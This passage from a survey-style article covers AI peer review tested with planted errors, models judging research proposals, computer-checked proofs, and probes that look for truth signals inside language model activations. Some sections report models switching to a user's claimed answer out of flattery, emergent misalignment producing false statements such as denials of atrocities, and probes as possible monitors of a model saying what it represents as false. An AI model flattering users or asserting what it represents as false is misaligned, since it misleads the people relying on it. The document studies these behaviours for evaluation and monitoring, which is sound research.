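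GPT 5 also found 30.9 per cent of the errors that it had planted itself, although the test includes only those that it had missed in an earlier search. In that search, GPT 5 read the paper's source code rather than a PDF, and the scoring was stricter. Still, the result suggests that a model may be able to find an error that it missed before, just as it may correct a wrong answer when the user rewords the question.

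Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which human experts missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance. They also cite research suggesting that reviewers judge each criterion less well when they have to judge several at once. But none of the planted-error studies of language models reports how many of the same errors human reviewers would catch, so we can't say whether a model's detection rate of 27 or 39 per cent is better or worse than a typical referee's.

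### 357 errors in 30 new preprints

The models in these experiments are mostly small or more than a year old. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July. Both dates fall after the training cutoffs of all the models involved.

The researchers had language models plant errors in citations, numbers, mathematics and general matters such as the consistency of the argument. Each type of error had subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle numerical error changed the second decimal of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. The researchers made three altered copies of each preprint, each with up to four errors, and kept one copy unaltered to measure false alarms.

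The short prompt was one sentence asking for a journal referee's report, and the detailed one gave 978 lines of instructions on what to check. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with compulsory checks. It downloads the cited papers, tests equations with computer algebra and recalculates numbers with code. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of errors found in astrophysics, then the percentage found in machine learning.

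| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3 / 13.3 | 55.8 / 55.6 | 32.5 / 40.0 | 48.8 / 66.7 | 36.7 / 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 20.9 / 57.8 | 79.1 / 84.4 | 55.0 / 77.8 | 58.1 / 68.9 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2 / 28.9 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 66.7 / 68.9 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18.2 / 57.8 | 79.5 / 91.1 | 75.6 / 91.1 | 72.7 / 84.4 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
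| Skepthical | 46.7 / 53.3 | 80.0 / 91.1 | 73.8 / 77.8 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 70.6 / 76.7 |

The best systems found most of the errors, including 57 to 73 per cent of the subtle ones, so some language models can find mistakes in work they have never seen. But results vary greatly between models. With the short prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro found only about 12 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 11 per cent in machine learning. The detailed prompt raised these figures to 37 and 51 per cent.

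Two small open systems found fewer than 3 per cent of the errors in either field. One of them was OpenReviewer-8B. Its developers trained it on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, but it did no better in machine learning than in astrophysics. Imitating reviews apparently taught it what a review looks like but not how to check a paper. Its small size may also have limited it.

Tools made little difference unless the prompt or the system's design led the model to use them. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, a program that let it run calculations and download papers. In astrophysics, with the short prompt, it only read each paper and replied, and found 28.8 per cent of the errors. With the detailed prompt, it wrote 21 Python scripts to check numbers and equations, and found 61.0 per cent. It never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have.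 Skepthical, which had to download them, found 46.7 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 26.7 per cent for Claude Code.

That advantage disappeared in machine learning. One reason is that 14 of the 45 citation errors in that field could be detected from general knowledge, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. But the models working from memory also caught more of the errors that should have required reading the cited paper. Zubeldia and colleagues conclude that the models are more familiar with the machine learning literature. However, GPT-5.5 also found more mathematical errors in that field, so machine learning papers may have been easier to check in other ways.

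Missing information explains the citation results well, since supplying the cited papers helped most where the models had apparently stored least. It doesn't explain why a longer prompt raised Claude Opus's detection of mathematical errors in astrophysics from 32.5 to 55.0 per cent, because the prompt described how to look for errors but contained no facts about the paper.

Models asked to find errors can also invent them. On the unaltered copies, fewer than 10 per cent of most systems' objections were clearly false, but the rate was much higher for mathematics. Among the leading systems, 30 per cent of the mathematical objections in astrophysics and 67 per cent of those in machine learning were false. The researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge these objections, which may have favoured Skepthical.

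The rate of false objections can also rise while their number falls. In machine learning, 12 of GPT-5.5's 131 objections (about 9 per cent) were false with the short prompt, compared with 9 of 69 (13 per cent) with the detailed prompt. The detailed prompt gave the author fewer false objections to deal with, but also fewer valid or debatable ones.

The test has other limits. It covers only 30 papers, language models decided which planted errors each review had caught, and a person checked those decisions for just one paper. Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes researchers make. Every planted error has a definite location in the text, unlike a badly chosen experiment or an idea that isn't worth pursuing.

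### Judging ideas that nobody has tested

A research proposal has no results to check, so its reviewer has to predict whether the project would work and whether the answer would matter. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can make these predictions for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers had reported strong confidence in their scores.

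They estimate that a human researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would average 50 per cent, but with only 92 pairs it could easily score anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. Fable 5 therefore did clearly worse than the estimate for humans, and its score was barely distinguishable from guessing.

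Newer models did no better, though they had improved greatly at other tasks. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun in which two scored near chance and one below it. A score slightly below chance wouldn't mean that a model had the experts' preferences backwards, since random guessing would also score below chance half the time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new models, had a similar impression of GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

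The labels in this test are experts' opinions, and nobody carried out the projects. The test would mark a model wrong for preferring a proposal the experts had rejected, even if the project would have succeeded. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Those limits apply to the experts as well, yet they still agreed with one another far more than the models agreed with them. But agreement among people with similar training may partly reflect shared habits.

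*IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a test that relies less on experts' preferences. Six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals from a collection of literature ending in 2025, and the researchers compared these with the papers people published in 2026. The proposals had many tasks and methods in common with the papers, but rarely had the same concrete approaches. An unusual proposal might be original, so the researchers also asked experts to compare AI proposals with the real papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst.

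This is roughly what one would expect from a system that is better at producing plausible proposals than at judging whether they would work. But a lack of information could also contribute, because researchers learn from failed experiments they never publish, and the papers used to train a model contain little about them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, and it can't have been in Claude's training data because nobody had proved the hypothesis before.

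The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a mathematician or a model states a theorem in exact terms, and every step towards it has to follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow, however convincing it looks to a reader. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but that is far easier than refereeing millions of lines.

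A checker like this gives a system a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. If each attempt at a proof has a probability $p$ of being right, the probability of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at one in a thousand, 5,000 attempts will produce at least one correct proof 99.3 per cent of the time. On average, about five of the attempts will be correct, but without the checker there would be no reliable way to identify them. So a system that finds proofs doesn't necessarily contain a model that can distinguish good proofs from bad ones, because the checker may be what separates them.

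Blind guessing wouldn't get far, however. If a proof needs 100 steps and each guess has an even chance of being right, a complete attempt succeeds about once in $10^{30}$ tries. If the 100 steps to aim for are already known, checking after each one reduces this to about 200 guesses. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it will help to prove the theorem. A person or a system still has to choose which results to aim for, and bad choices would produce true statements that never lead to a proof.

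For the Riemann hypothesis, part of that judgement was human. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A result from the previous month is better evidence about the model alone. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, and reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) explains that OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a proof checked in Lean.

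Much published work had relied on the assumption that this hypothesis was true, so a model's training text presumably contained far more support for it than doubt. A system that could only repeat what people usually write would have kept defending it. Both results show that a model can help reach a true conclusion that was absent from its training data, and the 3-SAT result shows that it can do so even when the conclusion contradicts an assumption made in most of that text.

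These results don't show that a model can make up for every gap in its training data. The definitions and many of the methods behind the results were already in print, and the conclusions followed from them by reasoning. A model with a 2024 cutoff could not have worked out by reasoning that the United States would capture Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, or who wrote an obscure article. A contradiction within a draft is more like a proof, because the model can work it out from the draft itself.

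### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if its answer can be checked reliably, as with a proof in Lean or a program that has to pass tests. Choosing a research topic is open-ended, because competent people disagree about what makes a good choice and may not find out for years whether they chose well.

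One possible explanation for the gap is training. As with factual answers, sounding convincing can raise a model's score from a human rater but not from an automatic checker. A model trained on ratings of research proposals may therefore learn to impress the raters without getting much better at judging what would work.

Peer review includes both kinds of task. The planted-error tests have answer keys, and Xi and colleagues have an automatic method for producing them, so developers could use similar material to train models to find contradictions. Nothing comparable exists for deciding whether a paper matters. We should therefore expect models to become good at finding errors in a draft well before they become good at judging its importance. The newest models do well on planted errors and poorly on *TASTE*, which is consistent with this, though the tests differ in too many other ways to prove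 it.

Social science shows a similar division. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI's research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. They found that the newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Study design has fairly well-established standards, such as ruling out other explanations, but there are far fewer standards for a good question.

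A model that can run a small experiment can test whether an idea works and correct a bad guess, rather than relying on the text alone. Hall and Myers mention analyses of "experimental research taste" in which AI's ability to direct its own research now exceeds an expert baseline. Running experiments is feasible in computing, where one may take minutes, but a reviewer of a proposed ten-year medical trial, human or machine, has to judge it before there are any results.

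## Do language models represent true and false statements differently inside?

A model might represent a statement as false and write it anyway, so we can't tell from its answers whether it has an internal truth signal. If it has one, its activations should differ between true and false statements. Researchers have found such differences in many models, at least for simple facts. They disagree about whether the activations track truth or something that usually accompanies it, and about how much the differences affect what a model writes.

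### How a probe works

As a model reads "The city of Paris is in France.", each layer of the network produces a list of numbers for each token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually take the list for the last token, since the network can draw on the whole sentence by then, and treat it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Building and testing the simplest probe takes five steps:

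1. Collect several hundred statements on one subject, half of them true, and label them.
2. Run each statement through the model and record its activations at a chosen layer.
3. Average the activations of the true statements to get $\mu_T$ and those of the false ones to get $\mu_F$, then subtract: $w=\mu_T-\mu_F$. This is the candidate truth direction.
4. Give a new statement with activations $h$ the score $w\cdot\left(h-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_T+\mu_F)\right)$. A positive score means that it lies on the true side.
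5. Repeat this with statements about other subjects.

The last step matters most because, with thousands of numbers for each statement, a probe can easily learn a coincidence in the examples, such as true sentences mentioning European cities more often. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but scores the false ones higher.

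Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether a probe could create a truth direction where there was none. They replaced Llama 3.1 8B's trained weights with random ones and fitted four kinds of probe to true and false statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0, so the separation comes from the model's training.

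### The first probes and the word "not"

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and three co-authors looked for a truth direction without labelling any statements. Their method pairs each statement with its negation. If the probe gives the statement a probability $p^+$ of being true and the negation a probability $p^-$, the method looks for the direction that minimises

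$$\left(p^+-(1-p^-)\right)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from setting both to one half.

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell instead used simple statements labelled true or false, covering six subjects such as cities and animals. They trained a small neural network to tell the two kinds apart from the model's activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then argued in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that a straight line is enough to separate them. They used the subtraction described above, and directions found with statements about one subject also separated true from false statements about others.

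Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on negated versions of its training statements. They also pointed out that properties other than truth fit Burns's formula. If most people believe that Paris is in France, then most people don't believe that it isn't, so a direction that tracks popular opinion would fit the formula equally well.

Negation can make a probe fail, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 3 if the two places named in the statement belong together and −3 if they don't.

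| Statement | Activation | Score, trained without negations | Score, trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 3) | 20 | 2 |
| Paris is in Australia (false) | (−1, −3) | −20 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia (true) | (1, −3) | −16 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 3) | 16 | −2 |

A probe trained on only the first two statements learns the direction (1, 3) − (−1, −3) = (2, 6). It classifies both correctly but gets both of their negations wrong, even though the first number alone would have been enough to classify all four. Training on all four statements gives the direction (2, 0), which gets them all right.

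This is essentially the answer that Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler gave in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They model an activation as

$$a=\mu+\tau\,t_G+\tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the subject, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ works for both kinds of sentence, while the polarity direction $t_P$ reverses with "not". If the two are at right angles, a probe trained only on affirmative statements gets negations backwards whenever $t_P$ is the longer one.

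*Social Priors* (2026) applied this method to Qwen3-32B and got an AUROC of 1.0 for both affirmative and negated statements. In 15 models, the same direction scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on 200 new statements. A detector with a high AUROC can still be of limited use. When the threshold was set to allow 1 per cent false alarms, the median detection rate was only 50 per cent.

### Early layers, small models and hard statements

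The relative strength of the general truth direction and the polarity direction changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes separated true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly but got negated statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10 per cent. The two were about equal by layer 12. In the middle layers, the general direction was stronger and the probes worked on negated statements too.

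One natural reading is that the early layers associate Paris with France, and only later layers represent how "not" changes the sentence's meaning. If so, a probe on an early layer detects something like word association, which is what people have in mind when they say a model has no notion of truth, but a probe on a middle layer detects more than that.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negations, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models. But they tested only one layer of each model. For Llama 3.1 8B it was layer 12, where the polarity direction is still as strong as the general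 one, so the two failures may be due to the choice of layer rather than the model. That explanation is less likely for Llama 2 7B, in which true and false statements on most subjects were hardly separated at any layer.

Probes do worse on harder statements, even in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations contained some information about whether the longer claims were true, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones.

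Their arithmetic results are better evidence for a shared signal. A probe trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. Sums and cities have almost no vocabulary in common, so a probe that had only learned which words go together shouldn't be able to do this. When the prompt began by asking whether the statement was correct, the average rose to 1.0. However, adding that question also made the truth direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original one, so researchers can't assume that a direction found with one prompt will work with another.

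### Facts, fiction and flattery

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether different kinds of truth share a direction in a model's activations. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within stories, and descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

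This generalisation is impressive, but it makes "truth direction" a slightly misleading name. The test counts "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, along with "I told the jury the correct information", which describes good conduct rather than a fact. Shanahan complained that a bare model treats questions about Neil Armstrong and Frodo in the same way, and this seems to hold for activations along this direction too. The direction may correspond more closely to "this is the right thing to say on the subject" than to "this is how the world is".

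To collect examples of flattery, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and gave a different answer. The probes for the other kinds of truth could hardly distinguish cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Some of the switches may not have been lies, because a claim of expertise is some evidence and the model may have changed its assessment. But probes trained on these cases separated them almost perfectly, so the activations did differ in some way when the model switched.

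Post-training seems to widen this gap. Probes for ordinary truth detected flattering answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 after post-training.

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the kinds of example together and found a direction that worked for every kind, with 85 to 100 per cent accuracy. They conclude that general and specialised truth directions both exist, and that a probe trained on a single kind of example picks up a mixture of the two. This would explain why earlier researchers disagreed. They acknowledge that the general direction may be only a sum of specialised ones that happens to work for every kind of example.

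### Typos, word order and translation

If activations track whether a statement is true, a spelling mistake shouldn't change them much. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models by adding typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranging them into Yoda's word order, and translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score could not come from using a probe on unfamiliar wording.

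Llama 3.1 8B's activations separated true from false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96 when the statements were simple and unaltered. The separation weakened as alterations made the text harder for the model to predict. Translation weakened it even more, although the translated sentences were almost as predictable as the originals. This fits Shah's finding that the same model judged Greek claims far better after they were translated into English. Negation did not weaken the separation, which suggests that the fault Levinstein and Herrmann found was in the earlier probes rather than in the activations.

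Haller and colleagues found no tendency for the separation to hold up better on subjects that the training data cover well. Statements about electrical engineering held up better under the changes than statements about American history, although the history statements were more predictable to the model. The researchers suggest that adding more text may not make this kind of knowledge more robust. Predictability is an indirect measure of coverage, though, because a sentence can be predictable for its style even if its facts are rare. History questions also tend to be long, and the separation was less robust on some subjects with longer sentences.

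Most users don't write in Yoda's word order, and heavy typos can make a name unreadable to people too. Haller and colleagues did not test ordinary paraphrases, which are hard to generate reliably, so their results show that the signal depends on surface form, but not how often this matters in normal use.

### Truth, or something that usually goes with it

"Paris is in France" is true, but also plausible, consistent with everything else people write about Paris, and almost universally believed. A probe trained on such statements may have learned to detect any of these properties. To find out which, researchers need statements that have some of these properties but not others.

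Negated statements can show whether a probe tracks truth or word association, because "Paris is not in France" is false but still links two closely associated names. A probe that tracks consensus would pass the same test, since people who accept a statement reject its negation. Bao and colleagues concede that their probes probably capture the overlap between fact and what people widely accept.

Marks and Tegmark built a control for plausibility, a set of texts labelled by whether they end in a likely or an unlikely word, with no facts involved. If a probe trained on this set can sort true statements from false ones, ordinary truth probes may be partly detecting likelihood. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on the set with Llama 3.1 8B and reports that probes using one way of reading the network transfer to true and false statements better than probes using another. The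 paper presents this as a success for its method, but the result also shows that likelihood and truth are hard to separate.

The same problem arises in logic. "All birds are fish; robins are birds; so robins are fish" is a valid argument with an absurd conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that the directions for validity and plausibility had a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means they are the same. The similarity between directions for unrelated concepts was close to 0. A probe for validity will therefore partly respond to plausibility, and vice versa.

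The most direct test compares an answer's correctness with the probability the model gives it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, using multiple-choice questions and four open models. They trained one set of probes on pairs in which the model gave the correct answer the higher probability, and another on pairs in which it gave the wrong answer the higher probability. The labels were accurate in both cases. On new questions, the first set of probes chose the correct answer more often than a simple rule based on the probability of the wording, and the second set chose it less often than that rule. This happened in all 12 combinations of model and test.

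They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one to which the model gave a higher probability. For Qwen2.5 7B on school science questions, this probe then chose the correct answer 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the simple rule. So a probe can appear to detect truth when it has learned only which answer the model treats as more probable.

These results count against the idea that a model's activations encode which answer is correct even when the model gives a wrong one more probability. If they did so along the directions that Yu and colleagues studied, the probes trained on the model's mistakes should have detected it. The results don't rule out a truth signal altogether, though. A person's confidence is also a kind of internal probability, and we wouldn't say that someone lacks a notion of truth because their confidence is sometimes misplaced.

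A better test would vary truth and popularity independently. For example, "Bats are blind" is false but familiar, and a probe that tracks truth should score it below a true statement that is no more probable as text. Haller and colleagues' probes separated right answers from common misconceptions in TruthfulQA better than chance, but they trained the probes on the same set of questions, whose right and wrong answers may differ in style.

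Expert consensus is even harder to separate from truth. If nearly all experts are mistaken, a model trained on what they wrote would presumably represent their view as true. This wouldn't be the probe's fault, since the model's activations could hardly reflect a refutation that nobody had found. A fair test needs cases where most of the training text is wrong but the model can work out the right answer.

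### Do models believe what they say in character?

Role-play can also separate truth from likely text. A model playing Charles Darwin is likely to say "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", even though the statement is false. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used 15 such characters in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, ten historical figures and five general types from the past. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed and other false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

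They put Llama 3.3 70B into character in several ways, from a simple prompt to further training. They then measured the truth probe's score, scaled so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also had the model assert one of the character's false beliefs and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a third test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the false belief.

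A comparison model had emergent misalignment, a side effect in which training on one narrow kind of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. This model made different false statements, including denials of historical atrocities.

| Further training | Rise in probe score | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
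| A written account of the character's outlook, with self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

A model trained on sample answers played the character almost perfectly, but the probe still placed the character's false beliefs close to other falsehoods. When challenged, the model usually withdrew them, often while staying in character. This resembles an actor reciting a line without believing it. The results of the deeper character training are harder to interpret, because that model defended the falsehoods about as often as the misaligned model did, but its probe score moved less than half as far.

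The small rise in the first row is some evidence that the probe isn't simply measuring how likely the text is, since role-play had made these statements much more likely. But the character's beliefs scored higher than matched falsehoods that the character would have rejected, so what the character would say had some influence. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves warn that the probe may track coherence or likelihood.

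A statement's probe score modestly predicted whether the model would defend it. The model defended about 7 per cent of statements that scored one standard deviation below the average, and about 27 per cent of those that scored one standard deviation above it. If the probe had picked up something irrelevant to how the model treats a claim, this relationship should not have appeared.

### Information that the model may not use

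A probe may detect whether a statement is true from activations that have no effect on what the model writes. To test whether a direction affects the output, researchers change the activations along it and see if the output changes. The usual method, called steering, replaces $h$ with $h+\alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along various truth directions as it processed 1,024 factual questions, and compared the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along the specialised directions raised the odds of the right answer by about 5 per cent on average. Steering along the general direction, which was best at detecting falsehoods of every kind, lowered them by about 7 per cent. They suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

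Steering had the smallest effect on questions where the model initially gave the wrong answer a higher probability. It mostly raised the probability of right answers that were already the more likely ones. Yu and colleagues found something similar in Gemma 3 4B. They built a direction from the difference between correct and incorrect answers and added it to the model's activations. This favoured whichever answer already had the higher probability, whether or not it was correct.

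Steering can help more when the prompt has led the model away from an answer it would otherwise give. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 8B to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the right answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing the activations from the false side towards the true side tended to raise that probability again. The model had the information but the false sentences suppressed it, as we would expect if the model had a truth signal it wasn't using.

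Interventions can also mislead, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change a model's output. A change alone therefore doesn't show that the direction represents truth. The output has to change in the way we would expect if the direction did represent truth, and it should still do so when the true answer isn't the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. None of these three experiments clearly meets both conditions.

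### A board that the model never saw

The clearest case of a network that represents a state of affairs and uses that representation comes from the board game Othello. Players turn over the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line, so whether a move is legal depends on what is on the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on games written only as the names of the squares in the order of play. The model learned to predict legal moves almost without error, though it was never given a board or any rules.

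Li and colleagues then trained probes that recovered the contents of each square from the activations. They also altered the activations as if a disc had changed colour. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that could never arise in a real game, so the network was using the information about the board to make its predictions.

Reading the board position from inside a model trained on Othello games at first seemed to need a complicated probe. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that a linear probe was enough if it was trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether it was black or white. When a truth probe fails, it may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong labels.

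Experiments with Othello show that learning to predict sequences can lead a network to represent what the sequences describe, leaving aside whether its internal states are really about a board, which philosophers dispute. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the position on the board completely determines which moves are legal and the training data contained no illegal moves. In ordinary text, facts determine only part of what people write, and some of it is false.

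### How prediction could reward tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues propose a reason why a network might learn to represent whether statements are true. If false statements tend to appear near other false statements, detecting one helps a model predict the rest of the text, which is likely to contain more. This is a simpler version of Joshi and colleagues' idea that models learn to distinguish truthful writers from untruthful ones, and it doesn't require the two groups to write in different styles.

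They tested it with artificial texts made up of two pairs, such as two countries, each followed by a capital. In a share $\rho$ of the texts both capitals are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that has memorised the capitals can check the first one and use the result to predict the second. With a very large number of possible capitals, the average saving in log loss is

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

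bits per text. It is largest, at one bit, when half the texts are correct. With 80 per cent correct it is 0.72 bits, and with 99 per cent it is only 0.08.

Small networks learned to do this even when 99 per cent of the texts were correct. They memorised the correct pairs within about 1,000 batches of training. After about 7,500 batches, a direction that separated true from false texts appeared quite suddenly, and at about the same time the networks became less confident of the correct answer after a false statement. A truth signal can therefore arise without anyone labelling anything as true, but in these networks it depended on memorising the facts first.

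It is less certain that real text has the necessary pattern, in which false claims cluster together. Ravfogel and colleagues point to a collection of news articles in which about 2 per cent of the events are labelled "certainly false", and two events from the same article are both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a meeting did not take place would count as "false", so the figures don't show that untrue claims cluster. Llama's reaction to false sentences is better evidence, because the model behaves as if untrue claims do cluster.

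### Scattered errors and consistent ones

In the artificial texts, the errors were random, while the correct capital was always the same. This gives the truth an advantage it may not have in real life, where many people repeat the same mistake. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared the two situations by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule for each type of problem produced all the wrong solutions.

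The usual way to measure a model's preference is to compare the correct solution with one wrong one, but this is unfair when a problem has many possible errors. Suppose there are 12, and a model merely copies the frequencies in its training data. It will give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error about 0.04, and so win every comparison without preferring anything. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the possible errors:

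$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{error}_i)}$$

A model with no preference now scores exactly 50 per cent.

| Model size (weights) | Random errors, compared with one error | Random errors, share | One false rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

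By the fairer measure, only the largest of these models gave correct solutions more probability than random errors, and only slightly more. The smaller models' shares are low partly because these models assign probability to solutions that never occurred in training. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, no model gave the correct solutions more probability. The shares for correct solutions are slightly below 50 per cent in this case because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts get more probability.

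The title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov has since largely withdrawn, that a network compresses its training data and a single correct rule is easier to compress than inconsistent errors. Two experiments meant to confirm this turned out to measure how many forms the errors could take, so the paper now treats compression as a motivation rather than a finding. A later experiment suggests that the predictability of the errors matters instead. In models with 418 million to 3 billion weights, the correct share was about 55 per cent when nothing in the problem indicated which error would appear, and about 44 per cent when one digit of the problem indicated it.

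In one exception to this pattern, the models preferred correct solutions to ones that followed a consistent false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution. The models are also very small by current standards, and results from arithmetic may not carry over to subjects like history or medicine. But in a similar test on Wikipedia paragraphs, the models also did not prefer the real paragraphs to false versions in which every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo".

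If this holds for larger models, pretraining can teach a network to discount errors that contradict one another, but not a falsehood that people repeat consistently. A truth direction learned this way would be most reliable on the facts researchers usually test, such as which country a city is in, because most sources get them right and the errors vary. It would be least reliable on popular misconceptions and coordinated propaganda. To do better on those, a model would need something besides agreement among its sources, such as reasoning that exposes a contradiction or post-training that rewards the right answer over the common one.

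## Can a language model tell when it does not know?

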